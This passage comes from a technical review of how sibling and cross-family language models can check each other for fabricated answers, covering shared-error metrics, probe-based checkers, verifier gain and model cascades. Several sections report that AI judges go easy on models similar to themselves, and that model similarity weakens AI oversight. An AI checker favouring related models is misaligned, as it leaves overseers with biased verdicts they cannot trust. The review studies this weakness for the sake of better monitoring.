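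In the earlier example with 96 shared errors, the large model would estimate the small model's accuracy at 65.6% instead of 60%, an overestimate of 5.6 percentage points (9.6 − 4.0). Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models acting as judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

A company's name is still an imperfect guide to which models share mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Two models can evidently be near-copies even when their developers present them as unrelated.

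Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models share fabrications. They supply a few plausible wrong answers, and every model that doesn't know the right answer may pick the same wrong one. Li found that models from different developers almost never gave the same wrong answer when they had to recall a rare fact without options.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 recent models, has the same limitation. The models that missed a four-option question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average may include questions that only one model missed, which would inflate it. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

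Some shared errors in such tests come from faulty questions. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)". If an answer key is wrong, two models that give the true answer will appear to share an error. This happens more often to accurate models, so it may contribute to the link between accuracy and shared errors.

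### Similar accuracy is not the same as identical mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Manrique and colleagues grouped their models by how often they chose the same option and found that Claude Opus 4.5 belonged with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, not with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They infer that shared answers reflect similar competence more than shared training.

Differences in accuracy alone could produce this grouping. Opus got 86.9% of the questions right, Gemini 90.5% and Sonnet 80.3%. If each model's errors were independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options, Opus would agree with Gemini on 79% of the questions and with Sonnet on 71%. The grouping therefore doesn't show whether Opus shares more mistakes with its sibling or with its competitor.

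A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrects for this. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The result is the chance that both would pick the same option if each sampled one answer. CAPA uses the average over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

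expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (n − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and n is the number of options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose each of the worked example's 1,000 questions had four options, and each model put all its probability on one option. The models are right on 80% and 60% of the questions, so the expected agreement is 0.48 + 0.08 ÷ 3, or about 0.51.

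| Shared errors | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.656 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.592 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.560 | 0.11 |

CAPA is positive even in the last row, where the models never give the same wrong answer. It is positive because they tend to get the same questions right: both are right on 560, compared with the 480 expected if their results were independent. CAPA separates similarity from accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish identical mistakes from this overlap in correct answers. Comparing answers fails to reveal a mistake only when both models make the same one.

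Goel, Strüber and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. More accurate models were clearly more alike. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The researchers compared only models from different developers, to exclude the effects of distillation and continued training, so the trend they found is not evidence about sibling models. It does suggest that the advantage of using another developer's model as a checker may shrink as models improve.

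### Is a checker from another family better?

Tan and colleagues tested checkers from both series on the same target, Qwen2.5 7B. They added a checker to their probe as follows:

1. Train one probe on the target's activations at the last token of its answer, using answers already marked right or wrong.
2. Run the question and the target's answer through the checker in a single prefill, and train a second probe on the checker's activations.
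3. Combine the two as (1 − λ) × target's probe score + λ × checker's probe score. Choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on a separate set of questions.

This method tests whether the checker's activations contain information about the target's errors, rather than comparing the models' answers. It requires labelled examples and access to both models' internals. The table gives AUROCs on self-consistent errors.

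| Checker | SciQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8250 | 0.8662 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (sibling) | 0.8357 | 0.8712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8453 | 0.8828 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (sibling) | 0.8689 | 0.9377 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8794 | 0.9511 |

Every checker helped, including both siblings. At each size, the Llama model beat the sibling by only 0.010 to 0.013. Replacing a small checker with a large one from the same series gained 0.033 on SciQ and about 0.067 on TriviaQA, three to five times as much. A large sibling was therefore a much better checker than a small Llama model. These results come from one target model and two question sets, and the paper gives no error margins for these differences.

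An earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues helps explain the gap between the small checkers. On SciQ, the probes on the two 3-billion-parameter models each scored about 0.813 on their own. Combining the Llama model's probe with the target's raised the target's score by 0.020, while combining the sibling's probe with it raised the score by 0.011. One would expect this difference if the sibling's information overlapped more with the target's. With the 72-billion-parameter sibling, the best weight λ was 1, so the final score did not use the target's own probe.

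Another comparison uses the same checker on different target models. On SciQ, checking with Qwen2.5 14B raised the AUROC by 0.015 for its 7-billion-parameter sibling, compared with 0.074 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.082 for a Mistral model. On TriviaQA, the gain for the sibling (0.046) fell between the other two (0.055 and 0.033), so a shared family was not always a disadvantage.

#### When the checker gives a verdict

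A checker may be more lenient towards answers from its own model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine tasks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The checker was given the question and the answer, wrote out its reasoning, and then labelled the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers measured its usefulness by verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers from the model being checked.

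Suppose a target is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it accepted 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain would be 9 points.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families. As checkers became better at solving the tasks themselves, they accepted more wrong answers from their siblings but slightly fewer from models in other families. Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the written solutions were among 12 of the smaller models, which form 24 same-family and 108 cross-family pairs. In both groups, a checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking.

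The study provides limited evidence about fabrication by siblings because the same-family and cross-family groups contain different target models. Part of the cross-family advantage may therefore come from judging weaker models. A strong Qwen3 checker's siblings are other strong Qwen3 models, while its cross-family targets include small Llama models, whose answers leave more room for improvement and may contain more obvious errors.

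The family labels are also imprecise. The "DeepSeek" family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, yet its 18 pairings with Qwen2.5 count as cross-family. If these pairs share more errors than pairs of unrelated models do, the study understates the difference between families.

Finally, checkers helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles and least on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku can be easier than solving one, but a model that never learned a date can't confirm it.

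Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B was lenient when judging its smaller sibling, Qwen2.5 7B. It judged 71% of the 7B model's free-text answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

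#### When both models judge the same claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, avoided the problem of different targets by giving all models the same true and false claims. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. For the comparison between families, they used linear probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. A shared error, which they call false agreement, occurs when both models accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on three quantities:

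false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both accept the same false claim is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If both models accept 20% of false claims, the lower correlation would reduce false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because 4 points would remain even if their errors were independent. The measured drop with that probe was even smaller, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another probe, false agreement was lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether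 two models are siblings reveals little about how many errors they share.

When the researchers compared only pairs of similar size, the difference in correlation was no longer statistically significant. They also warn that errors may be more strongly correlated when a checker evaluates text that the target wrote, as it usually does when checking for fabrication.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to measure part of the error that two models share without using an answer key. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. One of the two must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes, such contradictions accounted for 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the set of claims. In the rest, at least one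 model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those two answers are consistent with each other, so a check for contradictions can't distinguish them from correct answers.

The three sets of results are compatible. Using a checker from a different family usually makes errors somewhat more independent, but the benefit can be only about a percentage point, and a more capable checker may help more. Hamidieh and colleagues excluded the target's family from their checkers, which is sensible when equally good models from other families are available. If the only model from another family is much weaker, the evidence from Tan and colleagues favours the large sibling. An operator would do better to count shared errors on a sample of real questions than to judge by family alone.

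### Does distillation add shared errors?

Distillation should make siblings more likely to share mistakes, because it trains a small model to reproduce a large one's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. In the earlier example of two siblings guessing when a museum opened, both gave three invented years probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, as they would if one were perfectly distilled from the other. They therefore named the same wrong year 44% of the time. A sibling trained separately might favour a different year and give the same three years probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The two models would then name the same year only 28% of the time, and never at a temperature near zero.

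In practice, a student model is not a perfect copy of its teacher, partly because it is too small to store everything the teacher does. Distillation also affects a particular guess only if the training text leads the teacher to express it. If the text never mentions the museum, the student may still invent a year of its own. Pruning could make the two models more similar, because the small model starts with some of the large one's parameters.

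The evidence so far is indirect. Li found that variants built on the same weights often repeat each other's wrong answers, which suggests that shared parameters can preserve even arbitrary errors. Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors and found that Qwen2.5 72B repeats more of its small sibling's errors than Llama 3.1 70B does, but similar training data could explain that without any distillation.

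A direct test would be to train two small models of the same size on the same text, one from scratch and one by distillation, and count how often each repeats the large model's wrong answers. The count should include only questions that the small model and the large model both get wrong. Otherwise, a distilled model might appear to share fewer errors because it is more accurate, even if it copied more of the large model's mistakes. The developers of the Korean–English Mi:dm family already have two suitable 1.8-billion-parameter models.

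### When both models read the same falsehood

Some shared errors come from the training data. Tan and colleagues asked a model for the lightest of the widely used structural metals. It answered aluminium every time, but the correct answer is magnesium. They found blogs and informal articles that make the same claim, and suggest that such pages may have entered the training data, though they could not confirm this without access to it. If they are right, a checker from another developer offers limited protection, because it was probably trained on many of the same pages.

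Models can also pick up a shared error while a system is running. Many systems search the web or a company's files and put the results into the prompt. If a retrieved document gives the wrong date for a merger, two models that receive it will probably both repeat that date. Their agreement then shows only that they read the document the same way. Both models may also give the date consistently across samples and assign it a high probability, so resampling and cross-model perplexity would not detect the error.

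Withholding the document from the checker would restore some independence, but the checker would then contradict the target whenever the document contained correct information that the checker had never learned. The system often retrieves a document to supply such information. Giving the checker a document from a different source avoids this problem while keeping some independence, provided the second source didn't copy its information from the first.

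## When do siblings disagree although the answer is right?

Many false alarms occur because the checker doesn't know the fact and gives a wrong answer. Siblings can also disagree when both are right, or when one declines to answer. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers have tested only some of the remedies.

### The checker does not know the fact

Suppose a large model correctly says that a museum opened in 1931, and its small sibling, which never learned the date, says 1923. Comparing the two flags the right answer as a possible fabrication. Lu and colleagues, whose tests included pairs from the same family, found that larger checkers consistently rejected fewer right answers when asked to judge whether an answer was correct.

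Even models built to check answers sometimes reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic checkers, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a language model rejected 16% of the correct answers. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39% of the right ones.

#### Exchanging the two models' roles

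Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, measured how much depends on which model does the checking. The two models were GPT-4o mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different developers. The experiment used 190 hard mathematics problems:

1. The target answered each problem seven times at temperature 0.8. Shu repeated this three times, which gave 570 sets of seven answers.
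2. Shu marked every answer against the key and treated it as a vote, either "right" or "wrong". The majority decided the result.
3. One answer from the checker, marked in the same way, then replaced one of the seven votes. Shu averaged the effect over all seven possible replacements.

A single vote can change the result only when the count is four to three. With GPT-4o mini as the target, 59 of the 570 sets were that close, and DeepSeek's vote raised accuracy on them by 24.2 percentage points. Shu then swapped the two models' roles and ran two repetitions, in which 51 of the 380 sets were that close and GPT-4o mini's vote lowered accuracy on them by 11.2 points.

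| Target | Checker | Wrong majorities where the checker was right | Right majorities where the checker was wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31 of 33 | 6 of 26 | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o mini | 6 of 13 | 16 of 38 | −11.2 points |

The checker can repair the cases in the third column and spoil those in the fourth, but only when its vote replaces one of the four majority votes, which happens four times in seven. The change is therefore 4/7 × (31 − 6) ÷ 59 = 0.242 in the first row and 4/7 × (6 − 16) ÷ 51 = −0.112 in the second. GPT-4o mini made the results worse partly because it was often wrong, and partly because the stronger target already had the right majority in most of its close votes.

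Averaged over all the problems, the gain is 2.5 points and the loss is 1.5. The samples are also small. Before this averaging, the 95% confidence interval is 14.1 to 33.7 points for the gain and −20.9 to −1.2 for the loss. Shu chose some of the model pairs after seeing earlier results and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Shu therefore presents the loss as one repeated example of harm, not as a general rule.

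The procedure also needs an answer key, so nobody could deploy it. When Shu instead chose the most common of the models' actual answers, the gain was 15.0 points on 158 close cases, and the loss shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.9. A weak checker's wrong answer usually gets no other votes, so it rarely beats the target's top answer. A plain comparison of two siblings lacks that protection, because any different answer counts as a disagreement.

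#### Weighting the checker by its accuracy on the topic

One remedy is to give less weight to a checker on topics it knows poorly. The odds of an error after a disagreement are:

odds after = odds before × (share of wrong answers contradicted ÷ share of right answers contradicted)

In the worked example, the small sibling contradicted 52% of the large model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, so a disagreement raised the odds of error only from 0.25 to 0.43 (a 30% chance). On a topic the small model knows well, it might contradict only 5% of the right answers. A disagreement would then raise the odds to 2.6 (a 72% chance).

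No one seems to have published a test of weighting siblings differently by topic. Hamidieh and colleagues gave all their checkers equal weight and noted that this suits only models with similar error rates.

Overall accuracy may be a poor basis for the weights, because two equally accurate checkers can have opposite effects depending on which questions they get wrong. In one of Shu's programming experiments, the checker, GPT-4.1 mini, got 87% of its answers right, and the target got 88%. In the close votes, the checker was right only 5 times out of 14 and lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. Those 14 votes came from nine tasks, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Shu also randomly corrupted a strong checker's verdicts until its overall accuracy matched the target's. That checker still raised accuracy in close votes by 11.5 points.

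Estimating these error rates without an answer key is risky. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tried to infer them from how often a checker accepted the same work across repeated checks. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated rate of rejecting correct work was about 53 percentage points too low. An operator would do better to mark a sample of answers on each topic.

### The question has several right answers

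If you ask two siblings to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, one may say the Royalists and the other the Parliamentarians. Both answers are right, but they differ in meaning. If each model picks between them at random, they will disagree half the time.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 539 questions, one with a single right answer and one with several. They scored each measure on how well it ranked answers by quality, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on the others. All 16 measures scored lower on average when there were several right answers, although some scored slightly higher for two of the models.

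Each measure used only one model, so the results don't show how much a sibling comparison would be affected. The effect could be larger. If the target always answers "Royalists" and the checker always answers "Parliamentarians", and both are correct, resampling either model shows no disagreement, but comparing the two shows complete disagreement. Asking the checker whether the target's answer is acceptable would avoid this, if the checker knows both factions.

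An ambiguous question can also make siblings disagree when both are right. If a user asks who won "the final", two siblings may each name the correct winner of a different competition. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never asked which meaning the user intended. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes examining the possible interpretations of a question before the answers. This improved the detection of ambiguous questions, but the study did not measure false alarms from sibling disagreement.

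In long answers, siblings may both be accurate but include different facts. Comparing single claims helps to separate these omissions from contradictions, but it gives the checker no new information about the facts. In tests of Finch-Zk, which compares individual sentences, just over half of the sentences it flagged were correct, which suggests that many false alarms remain.

### The wording or the working differs

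Cross-model perplexity can rise when an answer is correct but the checker gives its wording a low probability. Suppose the checker gives every token of "opened in 1931" a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity is 1.11. If the target writes "opened its doors in 1931" and the checker gives "its" a probability of 0.05 and every other token 0.9, the perplexity rises to 1.98, although the year is as probable as before. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this weakness and consider cross-model entropy less sensitive to it.

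Scoring only the year would solve the problem in this example. Gorbett and Jana tested a similar remedy on school mathematics by scoring only the final number. Using that score to decide which questions to pass to the stronger model recovered an average of 0.665 of the accuracy gap, compared with 0.682 when they scored the full text and 0.5 when they chose questions at random. This fits the drop in AUROC reported earlier, so the remedy doesn't seem to help likelihood scores on such problems.

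Comparing only final answers looks better when the checker writes its own solution. Suppose a problem asks how many unbroken pencils are in 12 boxes of 8 if 5 are broken. One sibling may calculate 96 − 5 and the other 88 + 3. A comparison of the full texts could register a difference, although both reach 91. Hamidieh and colleagues compared full solutions to such problems and gained only about 0.03 in AUROC over self-consistency. They attribute the small gain partly to differences in style. Gorbett and Jana found that exact agreement between final answers worked well on the same kind of problem, though they used different models.

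Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, also ignored the reasoning and grouped answers by their final result. They did not compare this with grouping by the full text. They formed teams from 15 models and compared each team with its best member, using the same total number of answers. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member alone, by an average of 1.8%. The gains tended to be greatest when team members were similarly capable, and siblings of very different sizes are not.

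Even equivalent final answers can be marked as different. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several matching programs on different ways of writing the same mathematical answer. One program rejected 25% of the equivalent fractions and 35% of the equivalent square roots. Another returned no verdict in the 13% of cases where it couldn't interpret an answer, but made no mistakes on the rest. A system can therefore avoid some false alarms by recording "could not compare" separately from "different".

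Differences in reasoning can be a warning sign even when the siblings give the same answer, so a system that ignores the reasoning can miss errors. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a group of models immediately agreed on 746 medical exam questions and was wrong on 100 of them. The study therefore measures how much the reasons behind a unanimous answer differ, and whether the answer holds up against opposing evidence. A system could compare final answers first, then check the reasoning where the siblings agree.

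### One sibling refuses or hedges

A refusal doesn't contradict the target's answer, but a program that compares meanings may record it as a different answer. On OpenAI's test of short factual questions, the mini version of GPT-5 left 52% unanswered. If those refusals were spread evenly across the questions the large sibling got right and wrong, counting them as disagreements would flag about half of its right answers.

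The alternative is to treat refusals as missing. Suppose a checker is queried ten times, agrees with the target three times and refuses seven times. The disagreement rate is 70% if refusals count as disagreement and 0% if they count as missing. The second figure is fairer, but it rests on only three answers. If the checker refuses every time, the system has nothing to compare and must use the target's self-consistency instead.

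The system first has to recognize a refusal. *HALoGEN* (2025) uses a list of phrases that includes "I'm sorry", "I don't" and "Unfortunately,". Such a list would also catch "Unfortunately, the museum closed in 1931", which is an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a language model to identify abstentions, which include expressions of high uncertainty. By that definition, "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1931" could count as an abstention even though it supports the target's date.

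Apparently no one has published a test of whether treating refusals as missing improves a sibling comparison. Doing so may discard useful information, since models probably refuse more often on hard questions, where the target is also more likely to be wrong. Shu found a similar pattern in answers that were missing for technical reasons. DeepSeek sometimes used up its token limit before writing an answer, and an early analysis left out 44 sets that lacked a checker's verdict. Those problems were harder than average. When Shu later obtained the missing verdicts by allowing more tokens, the measured gain rose from 23.3 to 24.2 points.

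### The siblings' knowledge ends at different dates

Siblings can disagree when their training data ends on different dates. Meta's Llama 3 training data ended in March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter model and in December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter model. David Cameron replaced James Cleverly as British foreign secretary in November 2023. If asked who held the post at the end of that year, the larger model could correctly name Cameron while the smaller one named Cleverly.

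Putting a date in the question, such as "in January 2023", would remove this disagreement. When the user needs current information, the system could instead treat the older model's answer as missing. No published work appears to test either remedy on siblings, but question sets about changing facts, such as EverGreenQA, could be used to do so.

### Why more disagreement can be a weaker signal

False alarms also explain why disagreement is not always most informative on the tasks where models disagree most. Hamidieh and colleagues described each task with two measures. Redundancy is the number of questions that both models in a pair get right, divided by the number that at least one of them gets right, averaged over all pairs. Complementarity is the share of questions that at least one model gets right, minus the accuracy of the best single model.

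The invented example below compares two pairs of sibling models on 1,000 questions. Every model gets 600 right, and when both models in a pair are wrong, they always give different answers.

| | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 360 |
| Only the target right | 40 | 240 |
| Only the checker right | 40 | 240 |
| Neither right | 360 | 160 |
| Redundancy | 0.88 | 0.43 |
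| Complementarity | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Disagreements | 440 | 640 |
| Flags that are correct | 91% | 63% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Both checks catch all 400 of the target's errors. The complementary pair disagrees more often only because its checker contradicts 240 right answers instead of 40.

The real tasks followed this pattern. The AUROC of epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of −0.72 with complementarity, in addition to the 0.72 correlation with redundancy mentioned earlier. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC was about 0.70 for translation from German but about 0.50, no better than chance, for summarization. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest AUROC on summarization, 0.31, although it was the most accurate model. It wrote acceptable summaries 48% of the time, compared with 12–20% for the others, so its checkers were poorly suited to judge its summaries.

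The evidence for this contrast is weaker than these figures suggest. Epistemic uncertainty subtracts the target's own inconsistency from the distance between models. Without that subtraction, the distance did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.87 on translation and 0.71 on summarization. Another table in the same paper gives the epistemic average for translation as 0.38, which contradicts the 0.70. The summaries also had to match a reference closely to count as right, so some of those marked wrong may have been good summaries that stressed other facts.

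Accuracy could explain part of the correlation too. Every model got more than 90% of the translations right, so redundancy had to be above 0.80 regardless of which ones each model got wrong. With only about ten tasks, all tested on models from different families, the study can't separate the effect of redundancy from that of easy questions. An operator with a pair of siblings can measure the cause of these false alarms directly by counting, in a marked sample, the questions that only the target gets right.

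## How do cascades use disagreement?

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first. It escalates the question to a larger, more expensive model only when a test suggests that the cheap model's answer isn't good enough. Sibling models suit this arrangement, and disagreement can serve as the test. But cascades are designed to get most of the larger model's accuracy for less money, not to find fabrications.

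### From question to final answer

A typical cascade of two models has four steps:

1. The small model answers the question, once or several times.
2. A test converts those answers, or the probabilities behind them, into a confidence score.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets the small model's answer, and the large model never receives the question.
4. If it doesn't, the large model answers the question from scratch, and the user gets that answer instead.

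Most cascades never compare the small model's answer with the large model's. If a question stops at step 3, the large model never answers it, and if it reaches step 4, the system usually discards the small model's answer. The two-stage rule of Xue and colleagues has a similar structure, but it produces a warning instead of a replacement answer.

The average cost per question is the cost of the small model's answers plus the cost of a large model's answer times the share of questions escalated. If a small answer costs 1, a large one costs 10 and the system escalates 30% of questions, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, compared with 10 for always using the large model. If the test needs five small answers to every question, the average rises to 5 + 3 = 8, which removes most of the saving. The cascade is cheaper than always using the large model if it escalates fewer than 90% of questions when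 the test uses one small answer, or fewer than 50% when it uses five.

### The small model's own confidence

The tests that need the least computation use only what the small model has already produced. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) presented an early cascade for language models, in which a separately trained scorer judged each answer. The cascade matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost. *AutoMix* (2023) had the small model check its own answer against a supplied document. Because these self-checks are noisy, a router trained on as few as 50 examples then chose which model to use.

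Many later cascades rely on token probabilities, which require no extra computation. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared nine confidence scores on five sets of questions, using eight models from several developers. For each budget, Bouchard used half of the questions to search for the best combination of models and thresholds, and the other half to measure its accuracy. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget, with the largest gain on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. The search could combine models from different developers, so these gains don't measure how well cascades of siblings would do.

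*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system that keeps estimating, while the small model writes, whether the answer will turn out right. If the answer looks likely to be wrong, the system can hand over to a stronger model partway through, before the small model finishes.

All these tests have the same weakness as any check that uses only one model. If the small model gives a fabricated answer with high confidence, the cascade never sends the question to the larger sibling that could answer it correctly.

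### Agreement among several cheap answers

Sampling a cheaper model several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would not. In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning*, Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled 20 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They kept the most common answer if enough of the 20 agreed with it, and otherwise sent the question to GPT-4. The two models come from one developer but different generations, so they aren't clearly siblings.

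The most effective version had the small model reason in words for some answers and write a short program for others. Across six sets of reasoning problems, this cascade got 92.9% right at 40% of GPT-4's cost, while GPT-4 got 93.1% right. A similar cascade that reasoned only in words, with two sets of worked examples in its prompts, got 92.4% right at 57% of the cost. Agreement between different methods seems to be better evidence that an answer is right than agreement between repetitions of one method. The savings would be smaller compared with a single GPT-4 answer, because the GPT-4 baseline answered every question three times and took a vote.

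Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a newer pair from different developers, GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 nano answered each question five times, and the cascade passed the question to Opus when the answers conflicted. On their own, GPT-5 nano got 74.8% right and Opus got 92.1%. The cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than escalating at random with the same budget. This advantage depends on the quality of the confidence score. When Chen added noise until the score's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.51, the advantage shrank from 12.1 points to 1.2.

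#### Several small models instead of one

Different small models are less likely to repeat each other's errors than samples from a single model are. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) put a group of models at each level of a cascade and escalated when too few of them agreed (*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*). They report average prices 2 to 25 times lower than those of earlier language-model cascades. Their formula for the cost of *k* similar models is *c*₀*k*^(1−ρ), where *c*₀ is the cost of one model and ρ measures how far the models run in parallel. Five models cost five times as much as one if they run in turn (ρ = 0), and the same as one if they run fully in parallel (ρ = 1). The formula is reasonable for waiting time, but a customer who pays per token pays for all five answers even if the models run in parallel.

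*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) extended the method to text with no single correct wording, such as translations. Three small models each write one answer, and the system measures the similarity of every pair. It then selects the answer most similar to the other two on average. If that average similarity is high enough, the user gets this answer. If not, Llama 3.1 70B writes a new one.

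The table compares these cascades with the best ones that used a single small model's token probabilities. Both kinds had 40% of the computation that the 70-billion-parameter model needs. The last column shows how much less time the agreement cascade took than the large model when its quality was within 2% of the large model's (0.5% for translation).

| Task (measure) | Agreement cascade | Token-probability cascade | Llama 3.1 70B alone | Time saved |
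|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage (accuracy) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 | 60% |
| News summaries (overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 | 39% |
| French–English translation (learned quality score) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 | 61% |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory (accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 14% |

Agreement did worst on TriviaQA, the task closest to fabrication. Soiffer and colleagues explain that the small models knew too few of the answers, so their frequent disagreement was uninformative. The results on the other tasks probably overstate the benefit of agreement slightly, because the researchers report the best combination for each task and had many more trios than single models to choose from.

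Most of these trios combine models from different families. Two of them, for translation and TriviaQA, include Llama 3.1 8B, a sibling of the large model. But the system compared it with the other small models, not with the large one.

One smaller experiment used only sibling models. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 0.5B each translated a text, and if the two translations had low similarity, the text went to Qwen2.5 7B. The system used the 0.5B model's translation only for comparison, never as an answer. For German to French, translation quality averaged over all escalation rates was 0.6307, compared with 0.6263 for the best score based on the 1.5B model's own probabilities and 0.6130 for random escalation. The 1.5B model's own probabilities alone therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement over random escalation, and comparison with a much weaker sibling added the rest. The comparison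 also helped on two other translation tasks. This is direct evidence that disagreement between siblings can guide escalation, but it concerns poor translations rather than invented facts.

### The large model reads the small model's draft

A system can have the larger sibling read every answer from the small model in one prefill and escalate when the larger model assigns the answer a low probability, rather than relying on the small model's own uncertainty. This test can catch errors about facts that the small model never learned. Gorbett and Jana used cross-model perplexity in this way, and for siblings it worked well on multiple choice but much less well on mathematics.

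Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, apply the idea to single tokens. Ordinary speculative decoding, in which a large model checks a small one's draft, reproduces the large model's output exactly, so it often replaces draft tokens that were good enough. A speculative cascade keeps more of them. The rule that often worked best accepts a draft token if

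large model's probability for that token ≥ (1 − α) × large model's probability for its favourite token

The setting α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value tolerates more deviation. If a token fails the test, the system usually replaces it with one drawn from the large model.

The main experiments used siblings from Google's T5 family, which the researchers had trained further for each task. The table shows each method's speedup over T5-XL (3 billion parameters) when it matched T5-XL's quality with T5-small (77 million) as the drafting model.

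| Method | Translation | One-sentence summaries | Longer summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cascade | 2.46 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Speculative decoding with some deviation allowed | 2.17 | 1.28 | 2.07 |
| Speculative cascade, best rule for each task | 2.61 | 1.40 | 2.21 |

The speculative cascade was fastest throughout. The ordinary cascade, which used the small model's confidence to evaluate whole answers, was slower than the large model alone on both kinds of summary.

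Narasimhan and colleagues also paired Gemma 2 2B with its 27-billion-parameter sibling on eight tasks. On seven of them, the rule above matched the large model's quality while rejecting fewer draft tokens than the other methods. The exception was again TriviaQA, although the rule worked on two other sets of factual questions.

#### How the rule treats an invented date

In the earlier example of an invented year, the small model drafted "opened in 1923" and gave the year a probability of 0.9. Suppose α is 0.5, so that a token needs at least half the probability of the large model's most likely token.

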